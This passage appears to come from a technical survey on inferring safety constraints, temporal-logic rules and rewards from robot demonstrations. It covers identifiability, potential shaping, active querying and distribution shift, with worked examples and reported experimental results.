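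They tested the search on 12 common kinds of formula, generating 10,000 acceptable ten-step runs for each. The new search was faster than a simpler one that relied entirely on constructed bad runs. But its formula ruled out everything the true formula rules out in only five of the 12 cases, compared with three for the simpler search. So even with thousands of good runs, a search that preferred tight rules often missed part of the prohibition.

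Preferring the tightest formula that fits the demonstrations can also forbid harmless behaviour. Suppose the true rule on the coloured grid is "never touch red", and no demonstration touches red or brown. Then G ¬red and G ¬brown fit equally well, and neither is tighter than the other. If the user allows formulas with two more symbols, G ¬(red ∨ brown) is preferred because it is tighter than either. Combined with the drying rule, the false ban on brown would stop a wet robot from ever recharging.

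Roy and colleagues also applied the method to 10,000 runs of a simulated drone, after sorting them into three groups of similar runs. One resulting formula was that the drone either always glides or never does. This describes the runs, but they don't show that a drone must not start gliding halfway through one, and the sorting itself may have separated the gliding runs from the rest.

TeLEx, which Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) developed for signal temporal logic, applies the same preference to measured quantities. The user supplies a formula with blanks, such as "always stay more than d metres from the wall", and TeLEx fills in the numbers. Its tightness score is low if a demonstration violates the formula, highest if the demonstrations satisfy it by a margin just above zero, and falls as that margin grows. If the closest approach in any demonstration was 1.4 metres, TeLEx will choose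 d slightly below 1.4.

If the real limit is 0.5 metres, an inferred limit of 1.3 metres is much too strict. A robot that must stay that far from every wall can't enter a corridor less than 2.6 metres wide. More demonstrations in a large hall wouldn't correct the estimate, because nobody there has a reason to walk close to the wall.

### What the demonstrator gave up

A learner that simply prefers tight rules doesn't consider whether the demonstrator had any reason to do what the rules forbid. Scobee and Sastry (2019) take this into account in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the learner knows the demonstrator's reward R and that every move succeeds. Under the maximum entropy model, a trace ξ then has weight exp(R(ξ)), and Z is the sum of all the weights.

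A ban removes the traces that break it and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. Let p be the probability that someone with the same reward but no ban would break it. The sum of the weights then falls from Z to (1 − p)Z, so each remaining trace becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. If all N demonstrations respect the ban, it makes them

(1/(1 − p))ᴺ

times as likely as they were without it. If even one demonstration breaks the ban, its likelihood is zero.

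Suppose the shortest way to the kitchen leads through the study, and people would take it 60% of the time if there were no ban. If five people avoid the study, their runs are (1/0.4)⁵ ≈ 98 times as likely with a ban as without one. If the study is out of the way and people would enter it only 2% of the time without a ban, the factor is (1/0.98)⁵ ≈ 1.1, and the learner would need 227 such runs to reach a factor of 98. This is like the earlier comparison with random actions, but it replaces the random actions with a person who has the same goal and ignores the ban.

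The calculation also works for a rule about order if the state records the relevant history. If the state includes whether the robot is wet, for example, the drying rule becomes a ban on one kind of move. The strength of the evidence again depends on the map, and the runs provide little evidence for the rule if the direct route from the water to the charger already crosses a brown tile. Scobee and Sastry consider only bans on a state, an action or a feature, and suggest rules that depend on history as future work.

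Good runs also give little evidence of whether something is banned or just strongly disliked. In the 60% example, a penalty of 3 for entering the study makes the five runs 68 times as likely, compared with 98 for a ban, and larger penalties approach 98. Reward learning has the same difficulty. In maximum entropy IRL, if no demonstration touches a feature that some other route would touch, lowering that feature's weight always improves the fit. The weight keeps falling until the algorithm stops, so the final penalty depends on the stopping rule and, as with the lava, may be too small for another map.

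The set of bans with the highest likelihood forbids everything that nobody did. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time. In each round, they consider only bans that every demonstration respects, and choose the one that rules out the most probable behavior in total, not counting behavior that earlier bans already rule out. Together, the chosen bans remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size could remove.

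They stop adding bans when the next one would improve the fit per demonstration by less than 0.1. The improvement equals −ln(1 − p), where p is how often people would otherwise break the ban, so the algorithm adds a ban only if p is more than about 9.5%. With this threshold, it would never ban the study in the 2% example, however many people avoided it. A lower threshold would catch more real bans but also add more false ones.

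The first test used 100 simulated demonstrations of crossing a 9 × 9 grid from the bottom left to the bottom right. The algorithm correctly inferred bans on a feature, an action and several tiles. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading right would make that move anyway.

The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every blocked square, but with the marked squares off limits, people would be unlikely to enter the others. It also banned three free squares. The test shows that the approach can work on human movement, but Scobee and Sastry didn't compare it with any other method.

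### Demonstrations of several tasks

Someone walking to the kitchen has little reason to enter the bathroom, but someone going to brush their teeth does. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same prohibitions. They assume that the learner knows the reward for each task. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

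1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Compare what these policies do with what the experts did.
3. Adjust the constraint so that it penalises the behaviour of the trained policies more than that of the experts.

If a policy earns more reward than the expert by walking through a wall, the next constraint will penalise doing so. A tile that one expert avoids remains permitted if an expert on another task crosses it.

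Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can determine the constraint exactly under strong conditions. The experts must supply as many policies as there are pairs of a state and an action, no policy may be a mixture of the others, and each must reach the limit of what the constraint allows. A grid with 100 tiles and four moves would require 400 such policies. They consider exact recovery unrealistic and prove a weaker result. If enough tasks are drawn at random from a fixed source, a robot trained with the learned constraint will on average be nearly as safe and successful as the experts on new tasks from that source. Gold's theorem does not rule out this kind of approximate answer.

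One experiment tested the algorithm in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and simulated experts demonstrated ten tasks with different goals. The algorithm recovered most of the maze when it learned from all ten tasks together, but with only one task it learned false walls that would have blocked the robot on more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten results didn't work either, because each constraint included false walls where that task's experts hadn't gone. The algorithm had to learn a single constraint from the pooled demonstrations.

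Two simpler tests each used a single task and 20 simulated demonstrations. In one, the ant had to stay on one side of a line, and in the other it had to keep below a speed limit. The learner knew the form of the rule and had to find the number that set the limit. Kim and colleagues compared their algorithm with an earlier method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which samples runs that earn more reward than the demonstration and infers that they must include something forbidden. Averaged over three repetitions, the new algorithm's error was 0.000 for the line and 0.006 for the speed limit, compared with 0.311 and 0.246 for the earlier method. However, the earlier method's original sampling procedure was impractical for runs of more than 1,000 steps, so Kim and colleagues used their own adaptation of it in the comparison.

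### Tempting alternatives from a learned model

Many methods let a policy explore the environment or a simulator to find out what a demonstrator could have gained by breaking a rule. On a real robot, this exploration could cause the damage the rule should prevent. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents Counterfactual KKT, which instead generates the tempting alternatives in a model learned from the good demonstrations.

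The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The method takes 24 consecutive recorded steps, adds random noise to the actions, and uses the model to predict where each altered sequence would lead. It then estimates each sequence's total reward, including any reward the robot could still get afterwards. If an altered sequence scores higher than the demonstrator's own actions, the method treats it as forbidden, as in the earlier inference from better paths. A neural network learns to separate the forbidden sequences from the demonstrations. Training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to favour constraints under which the demonstrations are close to optimal.

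Zhang and colleagues prove that an alternative with a higher score must break a constraint somewhere if the demonstrator is optimal and the estimates are exact. Neither condition fully holds in practice, so they checked the alternatives against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the alternatives the method kept contained a violation, depending on the task.

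They then trained robots with the learned constraints and counted how many steps in each 1,000-step run broke the true rule. ICSDICE, the main method they compared with, also learns a constraint from recordings, but it needs extra data that may contain violations. For each task, it received 200,000 steps of this extra data in addition to the 50,000 expert steps that Counterfactual KKT used to learn the constraint.

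| Simulated robot | What the rule forbids | Violations with ICSDICE | Violations with Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant | Moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged ant | Turning certain joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | Bending the foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah | Going too far backwards | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker | Moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 |

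These are averages over ten repetitions, and the results sometimes varied widely between repetitions: the standard deviation for ICSDICE in the first row is 117. Counterfactual KKT did best relative to ICSDICE on the ant with a speed limit, where going faster directly increases the reward, so the incentive to break the limit is strong.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the inferred forbidden area matched the real one by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. The researchers counted the 15% of the floor that each method scored highest as forbidden, so the test compares where the methods place the forbidden area, but not how large they would otherwise make it.

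In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the learned constraints forbid by counting the steps each one allowed in the extra recordings from the five robot tasks. When they trained the network only on the tempting alternatives, it allowed no steps. When they used only the optimality conditions and the demonstrations, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Good demonstrations always leave room for both errors, forbidding too much and forbidding too little, and combining the two parts brought the result closer to the truth. The complete method still allowed fewer steps than the true constraint on all five tasks. For the hopper, it allowed 24% of steps, while the true constraint allowed 45%.

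### When the assumed reward is wrong

All these methods infer a ban from the difference between what people did and what their reward would have led them to do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers usually assume the reward is known because different combinations of a reward and a constraint can produce the same demonstrations. Fixing the reward makes it easier to single out a constraint, but any mistake in the reward is then treated as evidence about the constraint.

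Suppose the five people who avoided the study walked through the garden because they like the flowers. A learner that assumes they want the shortest route expects 60% of them to enter the study, so starting from even odds, it infers a ban at 98 to 1. A learner that accounted for the flowers might expect only 2% to enter and find almost no evidence for a ban. In the maximum entropy model, these expectations correspond to a difference of about 4.3 in the reward for entering the study. If each step lowers the reward by 1, misjudging a preference worth about four steps is enough to make the learner infer a false ban. More data makes the learner more confident in this mistake, with the odds rising to about 9,500 to 1 for ten people instead of five.

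One response is to learn the reward and the constraint together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, by Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), presents a method called MOCI that does this when demonstrators have different preferences. In the test, ten simulated runs came from a demonstrator who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and both had to avoid water. MOCI received the runs without labels. It alternated between estimating which runs belonged together, learning a reward for each group, and adding shared bans as Scobee and Sastry do.

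On a 5 × 5 grid, the mean squared error of MOCI's constraints was 0.027, or less than one wrong tile. Two methods that learn only constraints had errors of 0.25 and 0.36. Separating the two preferences contributed little to this advantage. In 50 further trials, MOCI's error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between trials. Learning a reward as well as constraints may have mattered more, but Shah and colleagues didn't test this separately.

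About 13% of MOCI's bans in those trials were false. In an illustrated example on a 6 × 6 grid, the false bans were on tiles that neither demonstrator had visited. MOCI also banned water and gave it a negative reward for both demonstrators, so the runs can't separate the ban's effect on avoidance from the negative reward's.

To test how well their method works with an inexact reward, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values. Violations increased on all five robot tasks, for example from 15.3 to 89.4 steps for the ant with a limit on its joints. When they also trained the network to match how the reward changes with small changes in state and action, the ant's violations fell to 67.0 steps. This is a mild test, since the network learned from the true reward, which nobody has for a human demonstrator. It also counts only violations, so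 it shows how often a wrong reward leads the learner to miss a ban but not how often it leads the learner to infer a false one.

### Prohibitions that leave no evidence

Some prohibitions are undetectable even with exactly the right reward. For example, nobody doing the laundry wants to put the cat in the washing machine, so for a rule against it, p is practically zero. The recordings are equally likely with or without the rule, and recording more loads of laundry wouldn't change that.

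The missing rule does no harm as long as the robot has the same goals as the demonstrators. Kim and colleagues argue on these grounds against aiming for exact recovery, since a robot needs to know only the prohibitions it might have a reason to break. But a robot's reward can leave out things that people take for granted. If the robot earns a point for every dirty object it washes, it has a reason to wash a muddy cat, and the missing rule then matters. Whether a learned constraint remains adequate after such a change must be tested separately.

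A method that forbids everything absent from the recordings would forbid putting a cat in the washing machine, but it would also forbid washing a new pair of curtains. The recordings show neither, so a person has to indicate which one should be prohibited, for instance by labelling a run with the cat in the machine as bad.

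## Finding out what the demonstrations leave undecided

Suppose a courier leaves parcels at the back door on all five of her visits to a house. Five visits are too few to tell whether she always does this or only usually does, but five hundred would be enough. She may prefer back doors, or she may use whichever door is nearest the road. If the back door of this house is nearest the road, more visits to this house won't show which explanation is right, but a single delivery to another house might.

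An answer is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. The courier's habit at this house is identifiable from her visits, but her reason for it isn't. A learner that doesn't distinguish uncertainty that more recordings would resolve from uncertainty they wouldn't may keep requesting recordings that can't help.

### Two rewards for the same behaviour

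Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The reward for each move then goes up by the discounted potential of the state the robot reaches, and down by the potential of the state it leaves:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot at a door can reach a charger either directly, by crossing a rug, or through a corridor. The run ends at the charger, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Let the potentials be 4 for the door, 20 for the corridor and 0 for the charger.

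| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to charger, across the rug | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 1 |
| Door to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 |
| Corridor to charger | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the original reward, the rug route is worth 5 and the corridor route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 1 and 14 − 0.9 × 10 = 5. Both totals drop by 4, the potential of the door, because every potential added on entering a state is subtracted again on leaving it. The corridor route is therefore still better by 4. But someone reading the shaped reward move by move would think that the corridor was the goal and that going from there to the charger was a mistake.

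The ambiguity remains even when demonstrators make mistakes. In the maximum causal entropy model, the difference of 4 means that the demonstrator takes the corridor 98% of the time under either reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes more generally that if two rewards lead to the same distribution of runs, no method can distinguish them from runs alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, including continuous measurements such as positions and speeds.

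Mistakes do reveal the scale of the reward to a learner that knows how error-prone the demonstrator is. Doubling every original reward doesn't change what a perfect demonstrator does, since it still always takes the corridor, but an imperfect one now takes it 99.97% of the time instead of 98%.

### What each kind of data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares data sources by the changes to the reward that each would fail to reveal, even with unlimited data. One source is less ambiguous than another if it reveals every change the other does, and some more. Here are four sources, from least ambiguous to most.

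| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that go undetected |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of any two pieces of runs, by a person who errs at known rates | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Comparisons of whole runs, by the same person | Also rewards for moves that no run can reach, and shaping with equal potentials for all starting states |
| Runs by a demonstrator who errs at known rates | Also any other shaping, and changes that keep the average reward of each action the same |
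| Runs by a perfect demonstrator | Also any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the demonstrator visits, such as doubling every reward |

In the first two rows, the person's errors help show how much better one piece is than another. If the person picks the better of two pieces 73% of the time, the standard error model puts the difference in reward at 1, and 88% would mean a difference of 2. If the person never errs, their choices reveal only the order. That may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance, because a robot that knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C can't work out whether to choose B or a coin toss between A and C. But errors reveal the size of the difference only if people err exactly as the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues note that real demonstrators are rarely perfect and rarely err in just this way.

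Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same environment. A learner that infers the table's shaped reward still sends the robot through the corridor. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the sources they study determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data.

### When the reward moves to another building

Suppose the robot moves to a building where the corridor door is locked, so the robot stays in place when it tries to enter the corridor. Many learners store one reward for each state and action. The original reward gives 0 for trying the corridor and 5 for crossing the rug, so the robot crosses the rug. The shaped reward gives 14 for trying the corridor, whatever happens next. The robot can collect 14 at every step, for a discounted total of 14/(1 − 0.9) = 140, so it pushes against the locked door forever.

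The shaping formula still works if the reward also depends on the state the robot actually reaches. A failed attempt is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, and crossing the rug is again the best choice. But nobody in the first building tried the corridor and stayed at the door, so the learner has no data on what a failed attempt is worth.

Letting the reward depend on the next state also creates a new ambiguity. Suppose that in the first building, a robot crossing a wet floor stays dry 90% of the time and falls into the water 10% of the time. Two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well:

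- 1 for staying dry and −9 for falling in, which averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.
- −1 for staying dry and 9 for falling in, which also averages 0.

If the chance of falling in rises to 50% in the second building, crossing is worth −4 under the first reward and 4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's dynamics differ between the two environments, we can pick any average value for that action and find a reward that produces it while fitting the demonstrations perfectly. They conclude that demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee good behaviour in another if the reward may depend on the next state.

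Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that depend only on the state and action. They first show that whether a reward can be recovered, even up to potential shaping, depends on how the demonstrator behaves. One of their examples has a single state with two actions, worth 0 and 2.

In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus for varied behaviour, so every action has some probability. If the rewards of two actions differ by 2, the demonstrator takes the better one 88% of the time, and the difference can be recovered as ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. With a different bonus, based on the squares of the probabilities, the demonstrator always takes the better action when the difference is 1 or more, so differences of 2 and 200 produce the same demonstrations.

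Even with entropy regularisation, a safety constraint can prevent a learner from determining the reward. Suppose the demonstrator may take the better action at most 75% of the time, and therefore takes it exactly that often. A learner that ignores this limit infers a reward difference of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 instead of the true value, 2. A learner that knows the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, so it cannot tell how much the demonstrator would gain without the limit.

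Their main theorem is that, with entropy or similar regularisation, a learner can find a reward that works under all dynamics close to the original ones and for any limits on the constraints if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. This constant is harmless in their setting because runs never end, so every policy gains equally. In the proof, they find two nearby sets of dynamics such that only the true reward, up to a constant, leads to the right behaviour in both.

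If there is more than one state and the learner allows every possible reward, demonstrations from a single environment never meet this condition. But the theorem is about all nearby dynamics, so a reward that fails the condition may still work in a particular new building.

The learner can also meet the condition by considering fewer rewards. In a simulated grid of 36 cells, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered the reward almost perfectly when they allowed rewards only on the 20 edge cells, where the true reward lay. When they allowed a separate reward for every cell, a small mismatch remained. More data couldn't have removed it, because the learner already had the simulated demonstrator's exact behaviour. The restriction works only if it is correct, so a person would have to know beforehand that the inner cells carry no reward.

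### Formulas that agree in one environment

Two formulas are equivalent over all traces if they accept exactly the same traces. They then express the same specification, so it doesn't matter which one the learner returns. Two formulas are equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every trace the environment can produce. They may still be different specifications, but no run in that environment can distinguish them.

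Roy and Huang give an example from Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a taxi picks up a passenger and takes them to their destination. With the predicates riding and delivered, two candidate rules are:

- F delivered: the passenger arrives at some point.
- F(riding ∧ F delivered): the passenger rides in the taxi at some point and arrives then or later.

In Taxi, the passenger can't arrive without riding in the taxi, so the formulas are equivalent here. In a city with a second taxi, that taxi might take the passenger instead. The first taxi's trace is then { }, {delivered}, which satisfies the first formula and violates the second. If the learner returned the first formula, the first taxi could satisfy it by waiting for the other taxi to deliver the passenger.

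Formulas have no counterpart to potential shaping if the learner can get a label for any trace. When two formulas aren't equivalent over all traces, some trace satisfies one and violates the other, and a correct label for that trace rules one of them out. Gold's theorem concerns learners that see only good runs, so it doesn't apply here. The labelled traces can include ones that the environment can't produce. For example, a person can say whether it would be acceptable for the passenger to arrive in another taxi even if there is only one taxi.

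### Questions that separate two formulas

Roy and Huang build their learner around such questions. It keeps a version space, which is the set of all candidate formulas that still agree with every labelled trace, and it takes a smallest one as its current hypothesis. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose another formula, the rival, from the version space.
2. Look for a trace that only one of the two formulas accepts.
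3. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the person whether the trace is acceptable, and remove every formula that disagrees with the answer. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.

To find a trace in step 2, the program extends possible traces one step at a time and works out what each formula still requires. In the pan example, after a step with neither heating nor boiling, no continuation can satisfy "heating U boiling", but "F boiling" still requires only that the water boil at some point. If it boils at the next step, the two-step trace satisfies only "F boiling". The program tries short traces first, so the person gets the shortest possible question. In an environment, it considers only steps that the environment allows.

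In the paper's main example, the true rule is the earlier one that forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The user first accepts the trace {pickup}, {deliver} and rejects the one-step trace {pickup, deliver}. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that the robot should deliver the object after a pickup. The learner derives G(pickup → F deliver) from this hint and first searches the formulas that fit it.

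At one point the learner's hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some step after every pickup but allows several pickups before that delivery. The rival formula is the true rule. The hypothesis accepts the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} and the rival rejects it. The user also rejects it, so the rival becomes the hypothesis. The learner stops when it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis. By then the user has labelled 16 traces, including the first two. Without the hint, the user has to label 20.

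Roy and Huang prove that the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the true one if three conditions hold: the true formula is among the candidates, the search always finds a distinguishing trace when one exists, and the learner compares the hypothesis with every rival. If the candidates express N different specifications, the learner needs at most N − 1 questions after the initial traces. This bound covers the worst case, where each question removes only one specification, but in practice a label usually removes many. If each label halved the candidates, 23 labels would reduce 5.1 million of them to one.

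The guarantee is weaker when the learner may ask only about traces the environment can produce. The learned formula is then equivalent to the true formula relative to that environment.

### Tests on 36 rules

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 known formulas. Twenty of them had three predicates, and for these the learner could query any trace. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments: an office, the taxi task, and two small grids where the agent needs a key to open a door. A program with access to the true formula answered the queries. The learner started with ten labelled traces and ran five times on each formula.

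| | Any trace | Environment traces only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with an equivalent formula | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80, relative to the environment |
| Runs that returned the true formula itself, up to notation | 85 of 100 | 30 of 80 |
| Average number of labels, including the first ten | 16.2 | 12.5 |

When the learner could ask about any trace, the average number of labels it needed rose from 10.6 for formulas of two symbols to 20.9 for those of seven. The two columns use different formulas, so comparing them doesn't show how much an environment reduces the number of questions. In 50 of the 80 environment runs, the learned formula was not logically equivalent to the true one, so although it was correct in that environment, it could be wrong in another.

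They also tried a shortcut that compares the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stops if none of them leads to a question. Depending on the order of the rivals, this found an equivalent formula in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs where traces could be chosen freely, but in only 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in environments. Many formulas agree within an environment, so all three rivals were often equivalent to the hypothesis even though other rivals weren't.

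A common safeguard is to test the final formula on random runs. If 60 runs all agree with it, one can be 95% confident that it misjudges at most 5% of runs from the same source. When the learner could ask about any trace, 60 random tests exposed all 44 of the shortcut's wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected misjudged at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. A formula can therefore be right on almost every run in its training environment and still be the wrong rule, and the rare runs it misjudges may be common in another environment.

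When the learner used hints about the type of rule to restrict its search, correct hints reduced the number of labels it needed by 10% for arbitrary traces and 16% in environments, but wrong hints lowered its success to 74 of 100 and 43 of 80 runs. Hints that affected only the order of the competing formulas never stopped the full comparison from finding the right one.

The simulated teacher never mislabels a trace. A real person sometimes would, and a single wrong label would permanently remove the true formula from the version space. The predicates are also fixed, so no question can add a missing one. The learner was also given the size of the true formula to within one symbol. When Roy and Huang raised the maximum size to nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Their operators don't include "weak until", so the drying rule already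 takes nine symbols.

### Demonstrations that touch the boundary

Constraint inference is ambiguous as well. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) notes that researchers often handle this by restricting which constraints the learner considers. Another way is to choose more informative demonstrations. If a robot always travels between the same two points, its shortest path touches a forbidden area only on the side it passes. Repeating the trip gives no information about the far side, but a trip between two other points might.

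Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, have the learner choose where each demonstration starts and ends. It represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. The steps are:

1. Fit the model to the places where earlier demonstrations pressed against the boundary, which the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions reveal.
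2. Draw several plausible boundaries from the model, and find the most uncertain point on each.
3. Choose a start and a goal near this point so that the shortest path between them is likely to touch the boundary there. The learner uses two ways of placing them, one for boundaries that bulge outwards and one for those that curve inwards.
4. Collect the new demonstrations and fit the model again.

For a round pillar, this puts the start and the goal on opposite sides, so that the shortest route has to bend around it.

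Qiu and colleagues compared their method with choosing starts and goals at random, measuring how often each correctly classified random points as allowed or forbidden. In three tests with a simulated wheeled vehicle, their method classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of the points correctly, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for random choice. With a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%. Most points lie far from any boundary and are easy to classify, so the error rate is more informative. For the quadcopter, it was 0.8% with their method and 5.8% with random choice. Their method also did better with a seven-joint robot arm, both simulated and real, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these tests.

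The demonstrations came from an optimiser that minimised a cost the learner knew, so the tests don't show how well people would respond to requests for demonstrations from a particular start. People would also need to be able to refuse a request, because the start may lie in the forbidden area. The method only requires a predicted probability of 0.55 that the start is safe, or 0.3 in one case.

### Choosing environments that settle more

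Demonstrations can leave both formulas and rewards undecided, but the remedies differ. A formula stays undecided when the environment never produces the traces that would distinguish it from the alternatives, and labelling hypothetical traces can resolve this. A reward can stay undecided even after the demonstrator has tried every action in every state, because behaviour shows only how the available options compare. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help in that case, but comparisons between parts of runs can.

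Changing the environment helps in both cases. In the city with two taxis, a demonstrator who still fetches the passenger gives evidence for the rule that requires a ride. In the building with the locked corridor, a demonstrator with the original reward would cross the rug, while one with the shaped reward, stored by state and action, would keep trying to open the door forever. Seeing a demonstrator cross the rug even once is strong evidence against the shaped reward.

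*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can determine the demonstrators' shared reward up to a constant, as the theorem on transfer requires. The environments are sufficiently different if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping under both sets of dynamics. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also reduces the ambiguity.

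The choice of environment can matter more than the number of environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of cells in different layouts. Teaching in the first grid produces a reward that works in both, but teaching in the second leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failures in the first.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which available environment the demonstrator should use next. It first goes through all of them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

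Their error bound has a separate term for each kind of doubt. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in a new environment but in none of the available ones, so more demonstrations in the available environments don't reduce it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how error-prone the demonstrator is.

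They tested this with simulated demonstrators in sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes from the start was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as one that went through them in turn was after 100. The proof doesn't cover the learner that chose from the start, because that learner skips the first phase. A version that spent a third of its demonstrations on the first phase caught up after about 60. In another experiment, where all the environments revealed the same information about the reward, choosing between them gave no advantage.

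The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. A simulated demonstrator in such a maze moves at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another. A person would be more likely to stop and ask what was wrong with the maze, and a learner that expected random movement could mistake this for a preference.

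## Testing the result under changed conditions

A learned rule that is correct under the conditions of the demonstrations can be wrong under others. Suppose a company trains a robot on the coloured grid and then sends it to a swimming pool, where the chargers are in different places, the floor is slippery and the lamps give brown tiles a yellow tint. Each change is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of demonstration and use. A formula may still work after a shift that makes a reward fail, or vice versa.

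### What can change

The table lists six kinds of shift and what must be true for each form of result to stay correct. A constraint region is a learned set of forbidden states.

| What changes | A formula needs | A constraint region needs | A reward needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: the chargers move | Predicates that recognise the tiles in their new places | Boundaries tied to features such as colour, not to coordinates | The same, plus numbers that still rank the new routes correctly |
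| Dynamics: the floor gets slippery | A planner that knows the new dynamics | Boundaries that don't depend on how fast the demonstrator could stop or turn | Enough information from the demonstrations to settle the choices that the new dynamics create |
| Body: a heavier robot takes over | Predicates about events, such as "touches the wall", not about one robot's joints | New boundaries for the new size and brakes | Features that the new body can also produce, and costs that fit its own effort |
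| Task: deliver parcels instead of recharging | The prohibition in a separate clause from the goal | No false bans left over from places the old task never visited | A separate penalty, large enough for the new prize |
| Detectors: the lighting changes | Correct readings, including past ones that the rule remembers | Correct measurements of position or features | Correct readings of its features |
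| Norm: new chargers are waterproof | A person who deletes the drying clause | New demonstrations, or a person who redraws the region | New demonstrations, or a person who finds the right numbers to alter |

A formula looks robust in this table partly because other components handle so much of the task, such as the floor maps that located the mug and the coffee machine in Chou and colleagues' test. A formula can also be impossible to satisfy in a new environment. If the pool has no brown tiles, the drying rule forbids a robot that has touched water from ever recharging, and it doesn't specify what the robot should do instead.

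### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's brakes

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. The stopping distance is 10 metres with brakes that give 5 m/s² and 20 metres with brakes that give 2.5 m/s². A careful driver with the stronger brakes never hits the wall, but also never gets within 10 metres of it at that speed, because a crash would then be unavoidable. So this driver's demonstrations fit "never hit the wall" and "never be within 10 metres at 10 m/s" equally well.

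Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube, which is larger than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which failure is inevitable under the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind, even with the best steering and braking.

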